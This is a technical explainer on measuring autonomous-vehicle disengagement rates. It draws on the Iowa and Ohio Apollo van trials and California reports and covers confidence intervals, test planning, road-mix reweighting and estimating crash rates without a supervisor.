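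In one encounter, a turkey ran across the gravel. It appeared in the lidar data, but Apollo didn't classify it and, as far as Carney could tell, didn't brake or steer in response. Carney lists the phase's only animal encounter under automated mode, so the driver probably didn't take over.

Dust caused the opposite error, making the van react to obstructions that weren't there. On a practice drive before phase 4, the lidar picked up gravel dust and the van braked rather hard. In phase 6, a tractor and wagon on the far shoulder raised a cloud that drifted across the road, and the van steered and braked slightly for it. The Iowa team had seen something similar with water spray in phase 3. The State of Ohio describes three closed-track tests during a snowstorm, with a person driving at under 45 mph, in which the software detected the snow thrown up by the vehicle ahead as solid objects.

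The disengagement rates from both trials come mostly from fair weather, and none is for rain or snow. Carney reports no adverse weather in phases 4 and 6, the January drives took place under cloud, clear sky or mist, and the Ohio vans mostly went out in good weather.

Losing its satellite position was more dangerous for the van than dust. On a night drive on Highway 1 in May 2023, its position estimate degraded and the van drifted right, crossed the line and hit the rumble strips. The driver took over twice to steer back, then drove by hand until the signal recovered. Apollo never gave up control, and Carney counts no forced takeovers in that phase. Carney also describes an earlier case, before phase 4, when part of the software failed and the van left its lane without any alert. The engineers then added an audible warning for when the positioning or detection software falls more than 1.5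 seconds behind, during which the van travels 37 metres at 55 mph.

Weak phone coverage also kept the van stopped when it should have moved. In phase 5 the university used one of its own vehicles, fitted with flashers, as a stand-in for a stopped school bus, and had it send its position to the van over the mobile network. The team chose a spot on the gravel at the edge of coverage. The van stopped as intended, but on one drive the connection dropped twice, and each time the van stayed put after the stand-in had switched off its lights and left, so the driver had to take over. In phase 6 the van once received the message correctly but failed to stop, because engineers had accidentally overwritten the code that acted on it. The log linked that failure to a particular software build; without that record, it would have looked like a fault in the radio link.

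### Three routes around Athens

The Ohio team fitted Apollo to two Ford Transits and a Chrysler Pacifica. Its earlier car, a Ford Fusion running a different open-source system called Autoware, drove itself for only about a quarter of its miles in 2022, partly because the crew had to switch the system off whenever another vehicle or a pedestrian was present.

Each van carried a driver and two people who ran the computers. They drove three loops with different characters:

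| | Blue Route | Red Route | Green Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 13.0 miles | 20.7 miles | 8.4 miles |
| Roads | Downtown Athens, two roundabouts, narrow unmarked roads | Hilly, curving, wooded; some 60 mph highway | Country roads at 55 mph |
| Runs | 121 | 101 | 109 |
| Automated miles | 995 | 1,032 | 585 |
| Automated share | 67.9% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

The vans covered 3,822 miles in all, 68.3% of them automatically. That share appears to understate what they could do, because the total includes 82 runs that the crews drove entirely by hand, mostly to check maps or troubleshoot the software. The State of Ohio doesn't give the length of those runs. If they were as long as the average run, they would account for about 950 miles, and the vans drove about 91% of the remaining distance automatically. The share could be well below 91% if the manual runs were short.

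The disengagement figures are also inconsistent. The vans' computers logged 726 changes from automated to manual driving, which works out to one every 3.6 miles over 2,611 automated miles. The Ohio team instead reports 0.816 disengagements per mile and an average of 1.34 miles between them. Those two figures also disagree, since 0.816 per mile is one every 1.23 miles.

The team doesn't show its calculations, but averaging the runs' separate rates could produce numbers like these. Suppose a two-mile run has four disengagements and a 20-mile run has two. The average of their rates is 1.05 per mile, while six disengagements in 22 miles is 0.27 per mile. Short runs with many disengagements strongly affect the first calculation, and start-up problems in the Ohio vans cut some runs short. Many disengagements also lasted only seconds, and some came from a failed attempt to switch the system back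 on. The 3.6 figure is the better one for comparison because anyone can reproduce it.

It is harder to determine why drivers took over in the Ohio trial than in the Iowa trial. In the Transits, the crew pressed a button for one of about ten set reasons, most commonly "Location", "Other" and "Unknown". The Pacifica's crew used a voice recorder and typed in the reasons later, often as "Unknown". In the combined log, 229 entries listed no reason.

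In one 29-minute run on the Red Route on 19 September 2023, a van had 12 disengagements. The crew wrote "Oscillation" for three of them. They also noted that the van was over the centre line on a right-hand curve, that oncoming traffic was hugging the centre, and that there was a "tug on wheel". Two disengagements came 16 seconds apart with the same unclear reason, "Exiting without anchor", and may be one event. Someone outside the crew could not tell from these notes how many of the 12 were urgent.

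### Why many Ohio takeovers fell in town

The Blue Route had more disengagements than either of the other two routes. It also had fewer automated miles than the Red Route, so its rate of disengagements per mile was higher.

Students at Youngstown State University examined 502 disengagements, mainly from the Pacifica, and noted what was nearby. They found a junction at 147 (29%), a downtown street at 103 (20%) and a roundabout at 46 (9%). A disengagement could have several of these features, and a nearby feature didn't necessarily cause it. The percentages don't describe the whole trial because the students worked primarily with Blue Route data. The students also tagged 90 disengagements with a left turn, which is odd because the team had designed the Blue Route with only one left turn, at a light with its own left-turn phase.

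The crews' reports explain the pattern better. Apollo read traffic lights so unreliably that engineers gave the Transit drivers a small indicator showing the colour the software had detected. It also had trouble with roundabouts and junctions on a slope. It predicted the paths of other vehicles poorly, which matters most where many of them are close together, and it could not adapt to parked cars or roadworks that weren't on its map. It drove at the speed limit in its map even on busy streets where local drivers went slower.

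On the rural Green Route, the same habit annoyed people because here it made the vans too slow. Other traffic drove faster than the limit, queues formed behind the vans, and drivers sometimes took over to keep up. Still, the crews were most comfortable on this loop, which had little traffic and few junctions. It also helped that the route has only right turns when driven clockwise. The same is true of the Red Route, so the Ohio vans rarely had to make a turn like the left onto Highway 22.

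The van had trouble determining its position on the Red Route. Hills and trees blocked satellite signals, and some stretches had no phone signal to deliver the position corrections. The van strays from its path when it doesn't know its position to within half a metre. The Red and Blue routes had almost the same automated share, but for quite different reasons. Driving in a town requires better detection and prediction, while driving in a wooded valley requires a positioning method that works without satellites.

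### What a reader can conclude from each design

The vehicles averaged 3.7 miles per takeover in the last Iowa phase and 3.6 in Ohio, but the teams counted takeovers differently. In Iowa a co-pilot flagged them, while in Ohio the computer logged every change to manual driving. The Iowa van parked successfully 54 times in phase 6, and each time the driver then switched automation off to choose the next leg or drove out by hand. Carney doesn't count those as takeovers. Under Ohio's rule they would count, and Iowa's figure would fall to 3.0 miles.

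The Iowa team drove the same loop repeatedly, so the number of attempts at each place is known. Ohio's published results don't include this number. In Iowa, correcting a map fixed one junction, but the turns onto fast highways did not improve. The software, the maps and the drivers' confidence all changed between phases, so the table can't separate their effects. Carney reports miles by type of road and takeovers by reason but doesn't combine them, so her tables don't give a rate for gravel or for two-lane highway.

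Ohio's three routes make it easier to compare kinds of road, and its machine log doesn't depend on a co-pilot remembering to press a button. But the trial combined results from three vans that were not equivalent. One Transit had steering trouble for months, and the Pacifica's team got a second map of the Red Route with lower speeds because its drivers disliked the limits in the original. Drivers also said they needed about 40 hours to feel comfortable with the system, so early and late takeovers came from drivers with different levels of experience. However, the trial has some evidence of driver attention, which most disengagement figures lack. The Pacifica's drivers wore eye-tracking glasses for part of the trial, and the recordings showed them mostly watching the road.

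Both teams kept their raw data, including times and positions, for other researchers. Those researchers could recount the takeovers in both trials under one rule, leave out Ohio's map-checking runs, and match each takeover to the road where it happened.

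## Calculating a rate over mixed roads and its uncertainty

Even with a fixed counting rule and an attentive supervisor, a second drive over the same roads would usually produce a different disengagement rate. The Poisson distribution models this chance variation, giving the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a constant average rate.

Suppose a system disengages on average once every R miles. The expected number of disengagements over m miles is μ = m ÷ R, and the probability of exactly k disengagements is e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!. For a system that averages one disengagement per 100 miles, μ is 3 on a 300-mile trip. The formula gives a 5% chance of no disengagements, 15% of one, 22% each of two and three, 17% of four, and 18% of five or more. Two crews could therefore drive the same car over the same 300 miles, and one could have a single disengagement and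 report 300 miles per disengagement while the other had four and reported 75.

### A range instead of a single figure

The best single estimate of the rate is the number of disengagements, k, divided by the miles. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit k reasonably well. Its ends are first calculated as expected counts. The lower end is the expected count that would give k or more disengagements 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the one that would give k or fewer 2.5% of the time. In a spreadsheet, these are CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2k) ÷ 2 and CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2k+2) ÷ 2. For k above about 50, k plus or minus twice its square root is close enough. Dividing the miles by each end gives the range in miles per disengagement.

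Consumer Watchdog (2026) extracted three companies' totals from California's reports for December 2024 to November 2025. The last column applies the method above.

| Company | Automated miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

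Zoox drove almost eight times as far as Nuro, yet its interval is much wider relative to its rate. The number of disengagements determines this relative precision, so measuring a good system's rate takes far more miles than measuring a poor one's equally well.

The interval accounts for chance but not for differences in what companies count. If Zoox had counted another 44 takeovers during the year, its rate would have been worse than Waymo's, and readers could not tell from the calculation whether it had left them out.

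An average is also easy to misread as a limit. Consumer Watchdog, for example, says Nuro was "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". If disengagements fell at random, a system that averages 646 miles between them would complete a given 700-mile stretch without one about a third of the time. If Nuro's test miles were laid end to end, the longest run without a disengagement would probably be close to 4,000 miles.

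### What Nuro's fall can mean

Nuro reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles for the previous year, or one every 2,044 miles. Its rate per mile then roughly tripled, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 4 times the previous year's rate. If disengagements were independent, chance would almost never produce a change this large. Chance is a plausible explanation only if they came in clusters of about 25, each with a single cause.

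That rules out a chance result from small numbers, but other explanations remain. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved its tests to harder roads. It may have started testing a new vehicle or component, told its drivers to be more cautious, or counted more takeovers as reportable. Consumer Watchdog, which opposes Uber's plan to launch robotaxis with Nuro's technology, treats the fall as evidence against the robotaxi. That inference holds only if the robotaxi resembles the cars Nuro tested, which can't be determined from the totals.

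A change of roads could explain the whole fall in Nuro's miles per disengagement. Suppose its cars disengaged once every 3,000 miles on easy roads and once every 300 miles on hard ones in both years. With 5% of the miles on hard roads, the average would be about 2,070 miles per disengagement, and with 40% it would be about 650. Nuro could show whether its mix of roads changed this way by publishing its miles for each type of road. Until it does, the fall is a good reason to question the company, but it doesn't measure how the software changed.

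### Drives with no disengagement

A drive with no disengagements has no average miles per disengagement, because the divisor is zero, but it still provides evidence. If the true average is R miles per disengagement, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−m/R). Setting that chance to 5% gives the lowest R that is still reasonably consistent with the drive. Then m/R = ln 20 ≈ 3, so R ≈ m/3. Zero disengagements in m miles therefore support, with 95% confidence, a claim of at least about m/3 miles per disengagement.

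Moss's 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach without a disengagement support a claim, at 95% confidence, of at least about 910 miles per disengagement (2,732 divided by 3). A system that averaged one disengagement every 910 miles would still complete the crossing without one 5% of the time, and a system that averaged one every 2,732 miles would do so 37% of the time. Roy's drive covered 3,081 miles, during which he accidentally touched the wheel once. If that touch counts as a disengagement, the divisor rises from 3 to 4.74 and the drive supports a claim of about 650 miles per disengagement. Leaving the touch out raises the figure to about 1,030.

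By the same rule, Moss's later 20,000-mile streak would support about 6,700 miles per disengagement. But the rule assumes that the rate was constant, the events were independent, and nobody chose the miles because they were free of disengagements, and the streak violates at least the last assumption.

### Where the assumptions break

Disengagements often come in clusters. In Iowa, one full computer disk caused 20 takeovers on a single trip. The Poisson formula treats these as 20 independent events, so the interval it gives is too narrow.

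A crew can detect the problem by comparing drives. Suppose ten 48-mile drives have 4, 5, 3, 6, 4, 5, 3, 4, 6 and 20 disengagements, or 60 in 480 miles. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution, their variance would be close to their mean of 6, but it is about 25. Multiplying the margin of error by the square root of 25 ÷ 6, or about 2, widens the interval from roughly 6–11 miles per disengagement to roughly 5–17. With only ten drives, this correction is approximate. The crew should also find out why the last drive had 20 disengagements.

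Twenty drives around the Iowa loop cover 940 miles but only 47 miles of road. The data include a stop sign with a bad view twenty times and leave out any kind of junction that isn't on the loop. The interval therefore describes that loop fairly well but gives little information about other rural roads. Driving ten different loops twice each would cost about the same and give a better idea of how much roads differ.

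Selection has a larger effect on the long drives. If ten owners attempt the crossing in cars that disengage every 910 miles on average, the chance that at least one finishes without a disengagement is 40%, and with fifty owners it is 92%. An analyst who applies the rule for zero events only to the successful drive wrongly leaves out the miles from the other attempts.

Because of software updates, the miles may not all come from the same system. In a 2021 report on safety arguments, written for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues say that testing supports a claim about reliability only if every mile was driven with the same software version. Engineers can't easily argue that a machine-learning component behaves like its predecessor, because they can't explain in detail how either one works.

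When a disengagement rate covers several software versions, it can depend heavily on the period chosen. The trade site The Robot Report quotes Cruise as saying it averaged one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles over the whole of 2020 and one per more than 60,000 miles in the second half. Both figures can be accurate. The second better reflects the software at the end of the year, but a company could also choose a period because it makes the rate look good.

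### Following a rate that changes

An analyst can estimate how the rate changes over time instead of picking one period. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) does this with California's reports from December 2017 to November 2019. A recurrent event is one that can happen to the same car repeatedly, like a breakdown or a disengagement.

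Their model is still Poisson but lets the rate vary from day to day. The expected number of disengagements for one car on one day is the fleet's rate per thousand miles that day times the thousands of miles the car drove. Companies reported miles by month, so the researchers spread each month's miles evenly over its days. They fitted the fleet's rate in two ways. One used standard curves from software engineering, in which faults become rarer as engineers fix them. The other used splines, which join smooth pieces into a curve that can follow the data without a formula chosen in advance.

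The first rate column below is the plain average over two years. The last two are rounded values from the standard curve that best fits each company's data, converted to miles per disengagement.

| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Average | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 12,100 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 8,300 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
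| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 4,400 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,700 |

Pony AI's average of 4,400 miles per disengagement doesn't represent the performance of either the cars it started with or the ones it ended with. But the evidence for its hundredfold improvement is weak. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that each drove only about ten miles a day, and the uncertainty around its estimated rate over time is wide.

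To estimate that uncertainty, the researchers refitted the model many times, giving each car a random weight each time. All of a car's disengagements share its weight, so a result that depends on two cars varies widely between refits. A crew with a few long drives could weight whole drives instead. In simulations of small fleets, though, the method's 95% bands contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and they came close to 95% only above about 200 cars. Of the four companies, only Cruise had that many.

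Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars were more prone to disengage than others after accounting for mileage, and found no evidence of this at any company. With 43 events across 23 cars, or 58 across 32, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

The data did not include road type, so a falling rate could be due to better software or easier roads. The model can account for road type if the data include it. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that multiplies the changing rate by a factor for each recorded condition. For gravel, that factor would be the ratio of the disengagement rate on gravel to the rate on the reference road at the same stage of development. Fitting it requires the miles driven on gravel as well as the disengagements there.

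### Setting a pass mark before the test

Someone who needs a pass-or-fail decision rather than an estimate can set the distance and the maximum number of disengagements in advance. The car passes if it stays within that limit. The simplest plan allows no disengagements. It needs the fewest miles but fails many good systems.

The table shows plans for demonstrating at least 1,000 miles per disengagement with 95% confidence. Under each plan, a system that just misses the standard has about a 5% chance of passing. The last column shows how often a system that averages 2,000 miles per disengagement would pass.

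| Disengagements allowed | Miles needed | Chance that a system averaging 2,000 miles passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 77% |

If the test allows no disengagements, the good system fails almost four times out of five. The crew can't then extend the test until the car passes, because that would also give a bad system repeated chances. A strict limit also pressures the supervising driver not to disengage, as a streak counter does.

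*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explicitly balances two risks. The *consumer's risk* is the probability that a system that passed is worse than the customer's limit, and the *producer's risk* is the probability that a system that failed was good enough. In the paper's main example, cars drive 210 miles a day, the customer's limit is about one disengagement per 13,100 miles, and the producer considers about one per 16,200 good enough.

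If the tester limits the consumer's risk to 8.6%, the plan that allows no disengagements has a producer's risk of about 31% and about a 25% chance of a pass. A plan with 1,302 vehicle-days (about 273,000 miles) that allows 21 disengagements cuts the producer's risk to 9.9% and raises the chance of a pass to 76%. A tester with a smaller budget could run 687 vehicle-days and allow 10 disengagements, with a producer's risk of 18.2%.

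These plans rely heavily on history. Their risk calculations combine the test result with Waymo's California reports from 2017 to 2019, which make a very bad system improbable before the test begins. By the ordinary Poisson formula, a system exactly at the customer's limit would have about 21 disengagements in 1,302 vehicle-days, so it would pass more than half the time. The plan is reasonable for a new batch of cars similar to those that produced the history. A new system on gravel has no comparable history, so the simple table above is safer.

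Zheng and colleagues also plan tests for a system that improves over time. One plan has five cars drive 200 miles a day for 157 days and allows up to 11 disengagements. The plan assumes that the system will keep following the trend in its past data, which would not be true after a bad update.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a more cautious way to use earlier evidence. Before the test, engineers state only how confident they are that the failure rate is below some value, and the calculation uses the least favourable belief that fits their statement. Suppose they want to demonstrate at least 1,000 miles per disengagement and are already 90% sure that the system averages 10,000 or more. They need about 830 miles without a disengagement instead of 3,000. If they are only 10% sure, they need about 5,700. The smaller requirement is justified only if the engineers can support the 90% with evidence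 such as simulation or component tests.

### How the road mix drives the result

The calculations so far count all miles equally, but on a mixed route the difficult miles usually determine the overall disengagement rate. Suppose a system disengages once per 10,000 miles on interstates and once per 50 miles on unmarked roads. These rates are invented, and every row below describes the same system.

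| 2,700-mile trip | Expected disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| All interstate | 0.27 | 10,000 |
| 200 miles unmarked | 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 | 635 |
| Half unmarked | 0.135 + 27 = 27.135 | about 100 |

In the middle row, unmarked roads make up 7% of the trip and cause 94% of the disengagements. Making the system ten times better on interstates would raise the figure only from 635 to about 670, but halving the disengagements on unmarked roads would raise it to 1,200.

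The average miles per disengagement on a mixed route is the total distance divided by the sum of the expected disengagements in each road group. For 2,500 miles at 10,000 miles per disengagement and 200 miles at 50, this gives about 635. Averaging the two figures by distance gives about 9,260, almost fifteen times too high.

### Reweighting to a target route

The same method uses test results from one set of roads to predict disengagements on another. Dividing the target route's miles in each road group by the miles per disengagement measured for that group, then adding the results, gives the expected number of disengagements. In this invented example, a crew has tested for 22,500 miles and wants a prediction for a 600-mile rural delivery route.

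| Road group | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Target miles | Expected on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate | 20,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 300 | 0.03 |
| Marked two-lane | 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Unmarked | 500 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 2.00 |
| **Total** | **22,500** | **22** | **1,023** | **600** | **3.03** |

The test average is 1,023 miles per disengagement, but the estimate for the target route is 198. Each group's variance is its number of disengagements times the square of the ratio of its target miles to its test miles. The square root of the summed variances, about 0.71, is the standard error of the 3.03 disengagements expected on the target route. Two standard errors either side gives a range of about 1.6 to 4.4 disengagements, or one every 135 to 365 miles.

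That range is for the average over many trips. Single trips also vary by chance, so even if the average is exactly 3.03, a driver could easily have one disengagement or six, and about one trip in twenty would have none.

Unmarked roads account for 80% of the squared uncertainty in this example, although the crew drove only 2% of its miles there. For the same total mileage, uncertainty is smallest when test miles are divided in proportion to each group's target miles times the square root of its disengagement rate. The crew would then drive roughly 2,200 of its 22,500 miles on interstates and 10,200 on each of the other two groups. If the rates stayed the same, the range would narrow to about 175 to 230. The crew doesn't know the rates in advance, but it can estimate them in a short first round of testing and use the estimates to divide the remaining miles.

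The crew would need a very different number of miles to get a good figure for each road group separately. Measuring a rate to within about 30% takes roughly 43 disengagements. That means about 2,150 miles on unmarked roads, at one disengagement per 50 miles, but 430,000 miles on interstates, at one per 10,000. The delivery route doesn't need such precision on interstates, since they add only 0.03 disengagements to the total.

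Reweighting can't supply a rate for a group with no miles. If the crew hasn't driven on gravel in snow, using the dry-gravel rate is a guess, and the crew should label it as one. A total-mileage requirement doesn't prevent such gaps. The California DMV's 2026 rules require at least 50,000 supervised miles "throughout the operational design domain" before most manufacturers can test without a driver, but the provision doesn't specify how many of those miles must be on each type of road. Reweighting also assumes that roads within a group are alike. The rate on an unmarked road in flat farmland may be a poor estimate of the rate on one in wooded hills, which is a reason to define the groups narrowly and test several roads in each.

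### Freeways against streets

California's data can't support this kind of reweighting, because the California Code of Regulations required a road type for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. That makes it hard to tell whether systems disengage more often on freeways or on city streets. The study of reports up to 2018 found disengagements less likely on streets than on freeways, and Ward's summary of it suggests that busy urban surroundings posed fewer unforeseen problems for the cars than fast, simpler roads did. Bloomfield and colleagues expect fewer disengagements on controlled-access highways than on crowded streets, but they did not measure this.

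The two positions may concern different quantities. Without miles by road type, the study can't have calculated disengagements per mile on each type from the public reports alone. A finding that depends on which disengagements appear in the data can also reflect where each company tested. In this invented example, both companies have fewer disengagements per mile on freeways than on streets.

| | Freeway | Street |
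|---|---|---|
| Company A, mature system | 20,000 miles, 1 disengagement | 100,000 miles, 10 disengagements |
| Company B, new system | 10,000 miles, 50 disengagements | 1,000 miles, 10 disengagements |
| **Both together** | **588 miles each** | **5,050 miles each** |

When the companies' figures are combined, freeways look almost nine times worse because the company with the poor system did most of its driving there. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Nobody can tell from the reports whether it happened in California, but Waymo's early testing on suburban streets shows that a leading company could do most of its driving on one kind of road.

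The Ohio trial recorded the mileage of each route and had a higher disengagement rate on its town route than on the hilly Red Route, but none of its routes was a freeway. Bloomfield and colleagues' expectation of a lower rate on freeways than on streets seems more likely to hold for a single mature system measured per mile, since a freeway has no crossing traffic and a car covers more miles in an hour there. It might not hold per hour, or for urgent takeovers alone.

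California's proposed replacements for disengagement reports could have the same problem. They include hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). A company that tests mainly on slower streets would report few such events however its cars brake, so a fair rate must divide the events by the miles driven on those roads.

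## What the rate says about crashes without a supervisor

People who quote a disengagement rate often want to know something else: how often the car would crash with nobody supervising it. The usual calculation is short. If a car averages 10,000 miles per disengagement and one takeover in ten prevented a crash, the same car without a supervising driver would crash once every 100,000 miles. That conclusion depends on four premises:

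- Every takeover marks a failure of the system.
- A known fraction of those failures would have ended in a crash.
- The supervising driver caught every failure.
- The car will later drive on roads like the ones where the crew tested it.

None of them is exactly true, but engineers can measure some of the errors and correct for them.

### A formula from takeovers to crashes

If C is the number of crashes per mile without a supervisor, the corrected calculation is:

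C = T × f + M − B

T is the number of takeovers per mile, and f is the fraction of them in which the car would have crashed if nobody had taken over. M is the number of crashes per mile from failures that the supervisor missed or caught too late. B is the number of crashes per mile that the system's fallback would prevent, for example by stopping the car on the shoulder.

Unneeded takeovers distort the disengagement rate, but they don't change the estimate of crashes without a supervisor if T and f come from the same log. Suppose a calm driver takes over 20 times and two of those takeovers prevent a crash, so f is 10%. If a nervous driver takes over 100 times on the same trip and two of those takeovers prevent a crash, f is 2%. T × f is two crashes for both drivers.

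In Waymo's 2019 Phoenix data, T × f is 29, the number of takeovers that ended in contact when simulated without the driver's intervention. M is 17, the number of real contacts with a supervisor on board. The total is 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or one every 133,000 miles. It includes contacts that Waymo's software did not cause. Of the 18 real contacts that Schwall and colleagues list, including one with nobody at the wheel, 14 involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind.

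Waymo's replay ran the car's own driving software, so f already includes any braking that software would have done. Subtracting that braking as part of B would count it twice. B matters mainly for forced takeovers, where the system can no longer drive and only the fallback could keep an empty car from crashing.

### Google's one in five

The best-known value of f comes from Google's first report to California, which covered 424,331 miles up to November 2015. Of the 341 disengagements reported, 272 were failures of the technology. In the other 69, drivers took over because they judged that safety required it. Google replayed those 69 in simulation and concluded that 13 of them, or 19%, would have ended in contact with something.

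At that fraction, Google's cars would have made contact with something once every 32,600 miles without their drivers. With only 13 events, the 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to 61,000 miles. The estimate excludes the 272 technology failures, because the one-in-five figure doesn't apply to them. Without a driver, the car would have had to rely on its fallback in each of those failures. The table shows miles per contact for different values of both unknowns, with M set to zero.

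| Share of the 69 safety takeovers that would have ended in contact | Fallback copes with all 272 failures | Fallback fails in 5% | Fallback fails in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 615,000 | 29,700 | 7,700 |
| 5% | 123,000 | 24,900 | 7,300 |
| 19% (Google's finding) | 32,600 | 16,000 | 6,300 |
| 50% | 12,300 | 8,800 | 4,800 |

Every cell uses the same miles and the same 341 disengagements, yet the results differ by a factor of almost 130. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, puts the US rate in 2013 at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. Most cells in the table show a far worse rate than that, and one shows a slightly better rate. The comparison is rough because a simulated contact may be too minor for anyone to report.

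Taking f from another source can produce even larger errors. Waymo's drivers in Phoenix took over more than 27,000 times, including all routine takeovers. Applying Google's 19% to that total gives over 5,000 contacts, but Waymo found 29 in its own replay. Google's fraction is too high here because it covered only takeovers that drivers had judged necessary for safety.

Another mistake, which makes the answer too low, is to estimate f from crashes that happened even though the driver took over. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews two studies of California's early reports, in which 0.5% and 0.8% of disengagements led to such crashes. For Google's 341 disengagements, 0.5% would be about two crashes, but its drivers prevented 13 contacts in the safety takeovers alone.

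Few outsiders can run a replay, so anyone without a measured f should publish a range like the one in the table.

### Failures that supervisors missed

Song and colleagues also examined 168 crashes reported in California from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the crash or a disengagement just before it. A disengagement occurred in 24% of the crashes, and nobody took over in the other 76%. In 68% of the crashes with a disengagement, the collision was the next event, so the takeover came too late or made no difference.

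Of the 168 crashes, 62% were rear-end collisions, and in 41% the automated car was standing still. A supervising driver can do little about a car approaching from behind, so inattention by supervisors does not explain all of that three-quarters. M therefore partly measures traffic, and the part that reflects missed failures is smaller than the raw count.

For the same reason, a crash rate recorded under supervision can't substitute for C. Over those five years, Waymo had 15 crashes per million test miles and Cruise had 67, against about 4.4 for US passenger cars in 2018. Song and colleagues warn that the test figures don't reflect how safe the systems were on their own, because people were still intervening. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because ordinary drivers leave many small crashes unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about 60% of crashes may be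 missing from the human figures.

Real crashes reveal only the failures that drivers missed and that had consequences. A crew can estimate the rest by having a second person review the video. In the invented example of that method, the driver corrected 12 failures and missed about six. If the missed failures were as dangerous as the corrected ones, the expected number of crashes without a supervisor would be 50% higher than the takeovers alone imply. They may be less dangerous, because drivers notice the frightening ones. But glare can make a failure hard for both the car and the driver to notice, and NHTSA's investigation of Tesla shows that such failures can kill.

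### Why speed matters more on rural roads

The formula gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a head-on collision. NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026) reports 1.56 deaths per 100 million miles driven on rural US roads in 2024, against 1.01 on urban ones. Rural roads accounted for 31% of the miles driven and 41% of the deaths. In rural fatal crashes, 72% of the drivers were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, while in urban fatal crashes, 66% were on roads with limits of 50 mph or less. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also reports that high-speed roads account for a larger share of deaths in rural areas than in urban ones.

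Higher speed makes the same mistake more harmful. Suppose a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared starts braking half a second too late to stop for a tractor. It hits the tractor at about 22 mph if it was travelling at 30 mph, and at about 29 mph, with 1.8 times the energy, if it was travelling at 55 mph. The difference is much larger when the car doesn't brake at all, as when it drifts across the centre line into oncoming traffic.

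Speed also raises f. With the same steering error, a car at 55 mph reaches the edge of its lane in little more than half the time it takes at 30 mph, so it has less time to correct itself. This matters most on rural roads, where 63% of deaths in 2024 were in crashes in which a vehicle crossed an edge line or centre line or left the road, compared with 36% of urban deaths.

Waymo's 47 real and simulated contacts in Phoenix included no road departures, collisions with fixed objects or rollovers. That is a good result, but a tester can't assume the same for gravel roads or two-lane highways, because Waymo's cars stayed on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. The 6.1 million miles they drove are also too few to draw much of a conclusion about deaths, since rural drivers average about one death in a road-departure crash per 100 million miles.

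In rural crashes, injured people are also more likely to die before they reach a hospital. In 2024, 67% of drivers killed in rural areas died at the scene, compared with 50% in urban areas. NHTSA doesn't separate the effect of harder impacts from that of slower help.

A tester should therefore estimate f separately for contact, injury and death in each road group. In a hypothetical case, a van has one takeover per 100 miles both in town and on a two-lane highway, and one takeover in 50 prevents a crash in both places. If one crash in 1,000 is fatal in town and one in 100 is fatal on the highway, then without a supervisor the van would have a fatal crash every 5 million miles in town and every 500,000 miles on the highway, despite having the same disengagement rate on both.

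### Whether the disengagement rate indicates safety

Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that the "disengagement rate is not a safety indicator." They call treating it as one potentially dangerous, because companies would then have a reason to improve the rate instead of the car.

Part of their argument is that unneeded takeovers and missed failures add noise to the disengagement count. The amount of noise changes as the system improves and drivers become less ready to step in.

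The fallback term changes as well. A fallback's success rate depends on the kinds of failure it has to handle, and retrained software fails in different ways. A stopping system that successfully handled nine in ten of the old version's failures may do worse with the new version, even if the stopping system is unchanged.

Their other objection is that a falling rate over several years doesn't show that every update was an improvement, and only the version now on the road matters for safety. Suppose a fleet drives 500 miles a day with a system that averages 20,000 miles per disengagement, and an update makes it ten times worse. The fleet still has a 17% chance of getting through the next week without a disengagement. A forecast based on the old trend would stay optimistic until failures began to happen sooner than predicted.

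Zhao and colleagues partly accept the reply that many disengagements are near misses, which help engineers find faults before they hurt anyone. In earlier work, the same team used 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data to fit models of how software faults become rarer. They compared the models' forecasts with what happened and used the errors to correct later forecasts. They consider this method useful for planning road tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe enough.

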